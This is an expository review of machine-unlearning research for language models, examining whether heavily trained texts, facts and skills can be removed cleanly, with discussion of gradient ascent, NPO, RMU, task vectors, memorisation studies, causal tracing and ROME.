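# Does Heavy Training on a Capability Make It Impossible to Remove Cleanly?

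## What removal means and what would make it clean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it no longer has a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. There is demand for it because privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, publishers object to models that recite their books, and developers worry about models that could help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted data costs too much to do on request, so most methods alter the existing one.

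One hypothesis is that heavy training on a capability spreads it through the network and ties it to other capabilities, until nobody can remove it without leaving traces or doing damage. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as removal.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on some examples (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats. In pretraining, the examples are enormous quantities of text, and the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning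 has the model produce its own attempts, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. None of these procedures puts its results in a labelled place. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a model is unlike a database because nobody can find and delete the parameters that hold one training example.

### Texts, facts and skills

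A "capability" is anything a model can reliably do. People may want to remove a verbatim text, such as a chapter the model can continue word for word, or a fact, which the model can state in many wordings and may have learned from thousands of pages. They may also want to remove a skill, such as writing working exploit code, which no sentence in the training data contains. Bogen and colleagues separate information a model observed directly in its training data from latent information, the patterns it derived across many examples. A developer can search a dataset for a particular article and drop it before training, but no comparable search finds "how to synthesise a toxic molecule".

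In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect skills to be the hardest to remove. They argue that knowledge is typically localised, whereas skills (which they call "capabilities", in a narrower sense) arise from many pieces of knowledge working together and so are spread more widely across the parameters. They base this prediction on how skills are composed and offer no measurements, so it needs to be tested.

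"Heavily reinforced" also has more than one meaning. A text can recur word for word, as a software licence does. A fact can appear in many wordings and contexts, as the capital of France does. A skill can also be central to what the training objective rewards, even if no document recurs. Grammar improves next-token prediction on almost every sentence, and coding skill raises the score whenever reinforcement learning rewards programs that pass their tests. Experiments do not always separate these meanings. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and made one group ten times as frequent, but they sampled the sentence templates again for the extra copies. The facts about the more frequent people were therefore both repeated and reworded, and either could explain an effect of frequency.

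### The tests of clean removal, and the retraining standard

Removal is clean if it passes three tests. The capability must be gone even when someone rephrases the question or approaches it indirectly. It must not return after a little further training, an effect researchers call relearning. And the model's other abilities must work as before. Barez and colleagues call these requirements generalisability, robustness to relearning and locality, and list two more practical ones, efficiency and resistance to attack. If the model has stopped showing the capability but the structure behind it remains in the weights, the capability has only been suppressed. Any loss in the abilities the model was meant to keep is called collateral damage.

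The formal literature uses another yardstick. Take a training set $D$ and a forget set $F$, the part of the data whose influence has to go; what remains is the retain set $R$. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", define exact unlearning as a procedure whose resulting models have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on $R$ alone. (It is a distribution because training involves chance.) Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to some tolerance $\tau$:

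$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained model, $\mathcal{L}$ means "the distribution of", and the distance can be between the models' weights or their behaviour.

Meeting this standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for clean removal. A retrained model may still have the target. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can remain. A model trained on a set of news articles scored 63 on questions about their content, and a model retrained without those articles still scored 33. One common unlearning method reduced the score to 0, which looks like better forgetting but is further from the retrained model's score. It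 also reduced the score on the articles meant to be kept from 54 to 0.

The other direction matters more for heavily reinforced capabilities. Yoon and colleagues argue that if the forget set also supported a useful ability, a truly unlearned model must lose that ability to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. In their example, a developer trained a model without permission on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and must now make it unlearn those solutions. If the model refuses to reproduce the solutions but still has the general skill they taught, it has not unlearned them. A method designed to keep the skill may be useful, but on this view it counts as suppression or editing.

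When a neighbouring ability declines after unlearning, the method may have broken something, or it may have correctly removed what the data had taught. Distinguishing these requires a comparison with a reference model retrained without that data. The ambiguity is probably worst where training was heaviest, because heavy training is most likely to have taught the model other things as well.

Nobody is going to produce the reference for the largest models. Yoon and colleagues reply that a definition can be valid even where it is impractical, and that researchers should name a proxy or claim less. Most of the field has settled for a weaker goal. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed more than 180 papers, states the working goal as a model that no longer memorises the content to be forgotten while preserving all other content. This assumes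 that the content to be forgotten can be separated from the rest, which the hypothesis about heavy training puts in doubt.

### How the common methods work

Most methods fine-tune the model on a loss with two terms. In the notation of Fan and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

The first term averages a forget loss over prompts $x$ and responses $y$ from the forget set. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, averages a retain loss over the retain set. The retain loss is usually ordinary next-token prediction, and the methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

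**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. It minimises the forget loss $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to the unwanted response. This loss has no lower bound, so cutting the probability from one in a million to one in a billion still reduces it, and the optimiser keeps changing the weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the result as catastrophic collapse, in which general performance quickly falls to nothing and the model outputs gibberish.

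Their remedy, **NPO**, adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss levels off. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. At the start the two models are identical, so the weight is 1. With $\beta=1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, so the updates weaken as the model forgets. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows linearly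 with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

**SimNPO**, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the log-probability of the response divided by its length. They argue that because NPO measures progress on each text relative to the original model, it can keep updating on weakly memorised texts that need little more unlearning and leave strongly memorised ones under-forgotten. Some of the difficulty of removing heavily trained material may therefore come from how a method distributes its updates across texts.

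**Refusal training** is a simpler method that fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the target. This changes the answer but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. When Krishnan and colleagues applied it to questions about their invented people, the models' score at completing the same people's biographies never fell below 98%.

Fan and colleagues compared these losses by making a model forget 5% of the 200 fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares this model with a retrained model on the forgotten authors. It is near 1 when the test cannot distinguish the two models and near 0 when it easily can.

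| Model | Forget quality | Overall utility | Recall of authors to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Refusal training | below 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The last column shows that SimNPO removed nearly half the model's recall of the authors it was supposed to keep, while retraining removed almost none. SimNPO still looks close to perfect in the first two columns. The utility score understates the loss because it averages recall of these authors, who are the closest to the forgotten ones, with general knowledge that hardly changed.

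**RMU** (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works inside the network. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast, NPO operates on outputs and RMU on hidden representations. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_F}\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(x_F)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(x_R)-h^{(l)}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(x_R)\big\|^2$$

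The program feeds a forget text $x_F$ into the model and reads the activations $h^{(l)}$, the numbers that layer $l$ passes on. It then adjusts the weights to move these activations towards $c\,u$, a random direction fixed in advance and scaled to length $c$. On a retain text $x_R$, it penalises differences from a frozen copy of the original model, with weight $\alpha$. After this training, the later layers receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. According to Dang and colleagues' analysis, they then produce low-confidence, often nonsensical tokens. The method works less well in middle and late layers, where the activations can be longer than $c$ and the forget term fails to converge.

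*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU alongside a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. An early version, called CUT, steered towards a direction computed from contrasting "novice" and "expert" prompts instead of a random one. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions dropped greatly. The retain set was general encyclopedia text, because the method worked better when the retain and forget texts differed clearly, and retain texts too close to the target risked reteaching the knowledge being removed. A retain term based on such general text protects abilities far from the target but leaves the closest ones unprotected. Researchers still compare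 new methods with NPO and RMU, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does on the same pair of tests.

**Task-vector subtraction** needs no forget loss. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a copy of the model to be better at the target, then subtract the original weights $\theta$ from the new ones to get a vector $\tau$. They then move the original model in the opposite direction, to $\theta-\lambda\tau$, where $\lambda$ is the step size. On a large image classifier, this cut average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, but accuracy on a control task only from 75.5% to 72.9%. The method did far worse with verbatim text in tests by Fan and colleagues, where a model that scored 99.6 for reproducing passages from a set of books still scored 99.3 after the subtraction.

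### The retain-forget curve

Each of these methods has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of steps, the weight on the retain term, or the length of the subtracted vector. Varying that setting gives a curve of how much of the target is removed against how much of everything else remains. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which transfers negated task vectors from one image model to another, reports points on such a curve. At half strength, the edit lowered performance on the targeted task by 23.0 percentage points and on two control tasks by 1.0 and 1.7 points. At full strength, the drops were 35.2 points on the target and 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. In a sweep towards near-complete erasure, the last eight-point drop on the target came with a 25-point drop on the control.

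The hypothesis about heavy training concerns the shape of such curves. In an example with invented numbers, a model has been trained lightly on one subject and heavily on another. It answers 80% of the questions on each subject correctly, where guessing would get 25%, and scores 70% on everything else.

| Strength of unlearning | Light subject: target / rest | Heavy subject: target / rest |
|---|---|---|
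| None | 80 / 70 | 80 / 70 |
| Low | 50 / 69 | 65 / 68 |
| Medium | 30 / 68 | 45 / 62 |
| High | 25 / 67 | 25 / 48 |

Reducing accuracy on the target to chance does 3 points of damage for the light subject and 22 for the heavy one. A researcher who looked only at the low setting would see that the heavy subject is harder to remove but miss most of the difference in damage, so a fair comparison needs the whole curve, or at least equal forgetting for both subjects. The curve also depends on the method as much as on the model, and a curve that is steep under one method can be shallower under a better one. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retain term from 0 to 2, forgetting and utility both improved, and they traded off against each other only above 2.

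### The links in the hypothesis

Heavy training could prevent clean removal only through a chain of effects. More training on a capability would have to make the network store it more strongly, so that small changes to the weights no longer remove it. Storing it more strongly would have to spread it across more layers and components. The wider it spreads, the more parameters and processing steps it would share with other capabilities. This sharing is called entanglement, and it could also come from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Anyone removing an entangled capability then has to either stop early and leave some of it behind, or continue and damage other capabilities.

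Each link in the chain can hold or fail independently of the others. Repetition might strengthen the trace of a memorised text where it is already stored, without spreading it. Spread might consist of redundant copies that nothing else uses, so that removal takes more work but does no harm. Sharing may depend little on frequency. A rarely practised skill, such as translating from a small language, could run almost entirely on machinery the model developed for more common languages. Extra training might even give a capability its own machinery and make it easier to remove. If a frequent fact survives an attempt at unlearning, that gives some support to the two ends of the chain, but the storage, spread and sharing in between still need their own evidence.

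## What repetition does to stored texts and facts

The hypothesis begins with the claim that the more a network is trained on something, the more strongly it stores it. This is easy to check for verbatim text, because researchers can count the copies of a passage in the training data and test whether the model can continue it. *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset for studying memorisation, calls the effect of repetition on extractable text the most widely corroborated result in the field. But strength can mean several things. A text can be easy to elicit but also easy to overwrite, and a model can recite a fact without being able to use it to answer a question.

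### The memorisation curves

The standard measurements come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a string extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when it is given the tokens that preceded the string in training and always picks the most probable next token. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on text from their training set, the Pile. A random sample would have contained almost no heavily duplicated text, so they drew 1,000 sequences of each length for each band of duplication, up to about 900 copies. The model had to produce the last 50 tokens of each sequence.

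The extractable fraction rose in a straight line against the logarithm of three quantities:

$$\text{fraction extractable}\approx a+b\log_{10}x$$

Here $x$ is the number of parameters, the number of copies or the length of the prompt, and $a$ and $b$ differ for each. For model size, $b$ was 0.19, so a model ten times larger reproduced another 19 percentage points of the sample. That line explained 99.8% of the variation. The share extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model rose from 33% with 50-token prompts to 65% with 450-token prompts. On the line for copies, going from 10 to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each additional copy adds less.

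Most of this text was not easy to guess. GPT-2, a similar model trained on other data, completed about 6% of the sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

How much a model memorises depends on more than the number of copies. A 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced 53.6% of sequences that had 100 copies, but a T5 model of about the same size, trained to fill gaps in text, reproduced only 3.5%. T5 even reproduced sequences with about 140 copies more often than sequences with somewhat more, apparently because many of the 140-copy sequences were mostly blank space.

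That oddity points to a weakness in any study of naturally occurring duplicates, because the texts people copy most, such as licences, differ from other texts in more than frequency. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by choosing at random how many times to insert each text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text, into which they had inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times. The table shows how well the loss alone separated inserted texts from held-back texts of the same kind in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

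| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller model needed more copies of a text to show the same memorisation, and so did models trained on more text. With the same insertions, memorisation grew more slowly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Memorisation therefore depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the corpus.

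The scores in the table also reach their ceiling at 64 copies. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) similarly reports that more repetition greatly changed the scores of texts a model had not yet memorised but barely changed the scores of those it had. A model that already recites a passage perfectly cannot score higher, though further copies might still strengthen its memory of the passage. Detecting this requires trying to remove the passage from the model.

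### Forgetting during further training

Ordinary training does some dislodging by itself, because every update made for one text changes weights that other texts may use. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, added unusual examples to the training data, stopped showing them, and tracked how long an attacker could still detect them. For secret strings, called canaries, they measured

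$$\mathrm{exposure}(s)=\log_2|S|-\log_2\mathrm{rank}(s)$$

where $S$ is the set of strings that could have been the secret and the rank is the true string's place when all of them are sorted by loss. Each point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech-recognition model, canaries repeated 20 times fell from an exposure of 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps of further training, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps the exposure was about 2, close to the level for strings the model had never seen.

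Models took longer to forget repeated examples. In an image classifier, the precision of an attack on examples shown ten times took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. Even then, it was higher than the precision on examples shown once and tested only 200 steps later. A language model with 110 million parameters forgot all its canaries within about 10,000 steps, including those with up to 100 copies, but the heavily repeated ones took longer to reach any given level of forgetting.

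This does not quite establish that the model forgets repeated material more slowly. Repeated examples start from a higher level, so they would take longer to fall to a fixed threshold even if all examples decayed at the same rate. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the starting point.

Later work gives more reason for doubt. When Wei and colleagues inserted their repeated texts only during the first quarter of training, their tests found little sign that the finished 1-billion-parameter model had memorised them. A model that saw the texts only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw them throughout.

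*Apertus* (2025), which reports on two open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, hints at the opposite order, with texts from the first 9 trillion tokens more strongly memorised than later ones. But the developers used Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training objective, and verbatim recall stayed at baseline however often a text appeared. Any difference between early and late texts was therefore between two levels of very weak memorisation. The paper is more useful as evidence that repetition need not produce verbatim recall if the objective does not reward the model for predicting every token.

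Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why some texts need so many copies. They split the change in a model's loss on a text into contributions from the examples in each training step. If $\Phi$ is the gradient of the loss on the text, averaged over the step, and $u$ is the part of the weight update that comes from one example, that example changes the loss by

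$$-\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u)$$

The cosine is positive when the example helps the model predict the text and negative when it interferes. The team applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and data, and compared memorised texts that had more than five copies with those that had five or fewer.

Another exposure to a text improved the model's prediction of it most when the text was heavily repeated. The cosine for this effect was between 0.3 and 0.4 for heavily repeated texts, about 0.25 for rare memorised texts and 0.18 for texts the model had not memorised. But from early in training, updates from the rest of the data interfered with the heavily repeated texts, and this interference grew as training continued. It stayed near zero for the rare memorised texts. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training constantly overwrites the repeated texts and each new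 copy restores them, while the rare ones lie in directions that other updates hardly affect.

If that is right, a frequent text may be strong mainly because the model keeps seeing it. Other data can only overwrite a text by changing the same parameters, so interference is also a sign of the parameter sharing that the hypothesis predicts. But the evidence is limited. The comparison used 32 texts per group, and the number of copies was not randomised, so texts that clash with the rest of the data may be the ones that need many copies before a model memorises them. The interference was also weaker in larger models.

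### How much a network can hold

Facts allow a different measurement, because a researcher can calculate how much information they contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. If a model with $P$ parameters has learned all $N$ people perfectly, it stores

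$$R=\frac{N\log_2(N_0/N)+N\log_2 S_0}{P}$$

bits per parameter. $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, which comes to about 47.6 bits per person. When a model's recall is imperfect, they reduce the count according to its remaining error.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large corpus can give a well-known fact thousands of exposures. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models across a wide range of sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. By this formula, a network with 100 million parameters would have room for nearly four million such people after 1,000 exposures and a little under two million after 100.

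The capacity figures measure how much a whole network learned, so they do not show that a frequent fact takes up twice as much space as a rarer one. A person's birth date contains the same information however often it appears. Training with more exposures made fuller use of the available parameters.

Repetition mattered far more when the training data also contained junk, meaning text with little knowledge worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk. Compared with a run of 100 exposures without junk, the capacity available for the useful facts was 20 times lower at 100 exposures, 3 times lower at 300, and 1.3 times lower at 1,000. Most real training data is irrelevant to any particular fact, so frequent facts probably have a much larger advantage there than the twofold difference in clean data suggests.

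### Why varied wording makes a fact usable

Those biographies came in many wordings. In an earlier part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested what happens without that variety. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of those people. They then asked it about the other half, whose biographies it had seen without any questions about them.

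| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One fixed text per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of sentences | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

With one fixed text, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but still failed the questions. Increasing the repetition to 1,350 passes over the same texts did not help, even with a model more than five times larger.

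To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple linear classifiers to read each attribute from the model's activations at different points in a biography. With fixed texts, the employer was almost unreadable (about 2% accuracy) until the token just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the person's name, birth date, city and university together, so a question that gave only the name left out most of what the model relied on. With varied and shuffled texts, only the person's name reliably predicts the employer, and the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text.

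Two forms of heavy training can have quite different effects. Training on identical copies strengthens one way of recalling one text, while training on varied copies links the fact to its subject, so the model can retrieve it when asked new questions. This fits the hypothesis poorly, because variation made the fact available in more contexts but tied it more tightly to a single point in the text, the name. The finding is about which tokens carry the information, and how many weights are involved remains an open question.

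Varied wording does not seem to take extra storage. In the 2024 experiments, models that saw fresh wordings stored slightly more facts per parameter than models that saw one fixed text 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to the fixed-text models wasting capacity on memorising sentence structure. In *Hubble*, when there were many copies of each biography, an attacker who knew only a person's name recovered more from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than from one trained on exact copies. But paraphrasing did not always help. Wei and colleagues also inserted paraphrased exam questions with their answers, and the model still failed the original questions.

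How wording and frequency affect unlearning is a separate matter, which needs its own experiments.

### How recitation uses general language ability

If repeating a text strengthened a self-contained record of it, someone could in principle delete that record. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested whether such a record exists. The researchers continued training partly trained Pythia models, each in two versions. The control version trained on the original data, and the treatment version trained on the same data with some of it replaced at regular intervals by new passages from web pages published after the dataset was collected. Any difference between the two versions then comes from the inserted passages.

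After seeing a passage once, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, even with small training batches, which give each example more influence than it has in normal pretraining. Huang and colleagues also examined texts that the same model appeared to have memorised from very few copies. Most were filled-in templates, variants of more common texts or predictable patterns such as number sequences. This complicates the comparison by Eichin and colleagues. They filtered out repeating patterns and code, but some of their "rare" memorised texts may still have had close variants elsewhere in the data.

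The number of copies at which memorisation began varied with the model and the text. A 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised longer stretches after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40, and later checkpoints of the same model memorised more than earlier ones. Passages with their tokens shuffled into nonsense were usually harder to memorise. So a model that is better at language in general needs less repetition to learn a particular text.

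The most direct evidence came from the smaller model's internals. The control model, which had never seen the inserted passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the treatment model recited. For the rest, the researchers copied activations from the treatment model into the control model and checked whether it then produced the memorised token. They did this separately for the two kinds of component in each layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token's activations by itself. For each component they calculated

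$$R=\frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}-p_{\mathrm{none}}}{p_{\mathrm{out}}-p_{\mathrm{none}}}$$

The three values of $p$ are success rates. For $p_{\mathrm{out}}$, the control model received the output of the treatment model's component. For $p_{\mathrm{in}}$, it received only the component's input and processed that with its own weights. For $p_{\mathrm{none}}$, the component received neither. If the component's weights stored the memorised text, the control model's version would be useless and $R$ would be near 0. If the component did general work, either version would work and $R$ would be near 1.

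In most layers $R$ was above 0.5. It fell to about 0.3 in a few early components, which probably store some of the memorised information. Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation is intertwined with general language ability, so removing memorised text without degrading the model will be very difficult. When they tried three removal methods on another small model, slightly altered prompts often brought the text back. For two of the methods, the share of passages recoverable in full rose from 22% to 56%.

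The conclusion about difficulty goes further than the internal evidence. The control model has nearly the same general ability but lacks the inserted passages, so weights with that ability and without the passages do exist, probably not far from the treatment model's own. Shared machinery makes such weights hard to find, but does not show that removal must do damage. The copying experiments also worked only for the next token or two, and they did not compare passages with few copies to passages with many. They are evidence that recitation shares machinery with other abilities, but not that repetition increases the sharing.

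### Strength and spread

More copies make a text easier to extract and, at least for a while, slower to disappear. There is much less evidence that they also spread it more widely through the model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without any MLP layers stored about as many bits per parameter as ordinary models after 1,000 exposures, but less than two-thirds as many after 100. Attention layers can therefore store facts on their own with enough repetition, but this doesn't show where a model with both kinds of layer stores a fact.

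Eichin and colleagues found traces of memorisation throughout Pythia, with a peak in the lower layers. Yet setting well under 0.01% of the 1-billion-parameter model's weights to zero stopped it from completing the memorised texts, including the heavily repeated ones, and raised its loss on other texts by less than 0.1. None of these studies inserted the same text at different frequencies and compared how many components the model needed to reproduce it, which would directly test whether repetition spreads storage more widely.

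## Where knowledge sits in the network, and whether knowing this helps to remove it

To test whether heavy training spreads knowledge through a network, researchers need to find where that knowledge is stored, a task they call localisation. Many also hope localisation will make removal cleaner, because if a fact sits in a small set of weights, a developer could change those weights and leave the rest alone. The hypothesis about heavy training relies on a similar assumption, that compact storage allows clean removal and wide storage prevents it. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether location matters in this way.

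### How researchers locate a fact

The best-known method is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". A program runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, it feeds in the prompt and saves the activations at every layer and token.
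2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, it keeps the noise but puts one saved activation back in its original place, then lets the rest of the computation continue.

If the probability recovers, the answer depended on information in that activation. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

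$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\mathrm{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer-15 activation at the last token of the subject's name, several words before the answer, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

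Tracing needs a separate run for every place it tests. Gradient attribution is cheaper and can score individual neurons, which are the units inside an MLP. An MLP's output is a sum,

$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the current input and $v_i$ is its value vector, a fixed list of weights. The gradient shows how much the probability of the answer would change if $m_i$ changed slightly. Some methods add up these gradients while raising $m_i$ from zero to its normal value, which gives a fairer estimate of the neuron's whole contribution. According to a short review in *SIMU* (2025), most of the work on locating parameters for unlearning used models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and few researchers have checked whether it carries over to models that generate text. Meng and colleagues found causal tracing more informative than gradient methods.

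Both techniques identify parts of a computation that matter for an answer. To test whether the weights there store the fact, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name form a key $k$, and the matrix of value vectors $W$ turns it into an output $Wk$, the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the program searches for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix:

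$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $k_*$ is the Space Needle's key, and $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$, which is close to zero if the two keys have little in common. On a test of 10,000 facts, edits of this kind raised the share of prompts that GPT-2 XL completed with the desired answer from 22.2% to 99.8%.

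### Editing works even where tracing finds little

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this by tracing each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and editing it at several layers. If tracing shows where to intervene, a fact's edits should work best at the layers where its tracing effects are largest.

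ROME's edits did not work better where causal tracing showed a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that ROME usually edits, yet ROME could still overwrite them.

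ROME's average success was over 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer left much more of the variation unexplained, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2%.

They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. Information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before, and the original may remain in the weights after the model stops outputting it.

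### Tests with a known location

Tracing fails to guide edits, perhaps because location doesn't matter or perhaps because tracing finds the wrong location. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used the fictitious authors in TOFU to create a case where the location of the knowledge was known. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 90% of the questions and answers to get reference models that had never seen the other 10%, the forget set. They then trained each reference model on the forget set but allowed only a random tenth of its value vectors to change, so whatever it learned from that set had to be in those vectors.

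Next they unlearned the forget set in two ways. The "oracle" version could change only the vectors that held the knowledge, and the "random" version could change only a different tenth of the vectors. They scored the results by extraction strength, which is higher when the model can complete an answer from less of its text. They then plotted forgetting against retention at many strengths of unlearning and measured the area under the curve.

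| Unlearning method | 8-billion model: random / oracle | 7-billion model: random / oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 / 0.593 | 0.609 / 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 / 0.619 | 0.638 / 0.639 |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.497 / 0.492 | 0.561 / 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 / 0.502 | 0.437 / 0.439 |

Knowing where the knowledge was stored made no significant difference in any comparison (every p-value was above 0.3). The choice of unlearning method mattered far more. In a separate test on ordinary fine-tuned models, existing localisation methods did no better than random selection. When NPO was restricted to a tenth of the value vectors in the 8-billion-parameter model, choosing the vectors at random scored 0.529, and the three localisation methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525.

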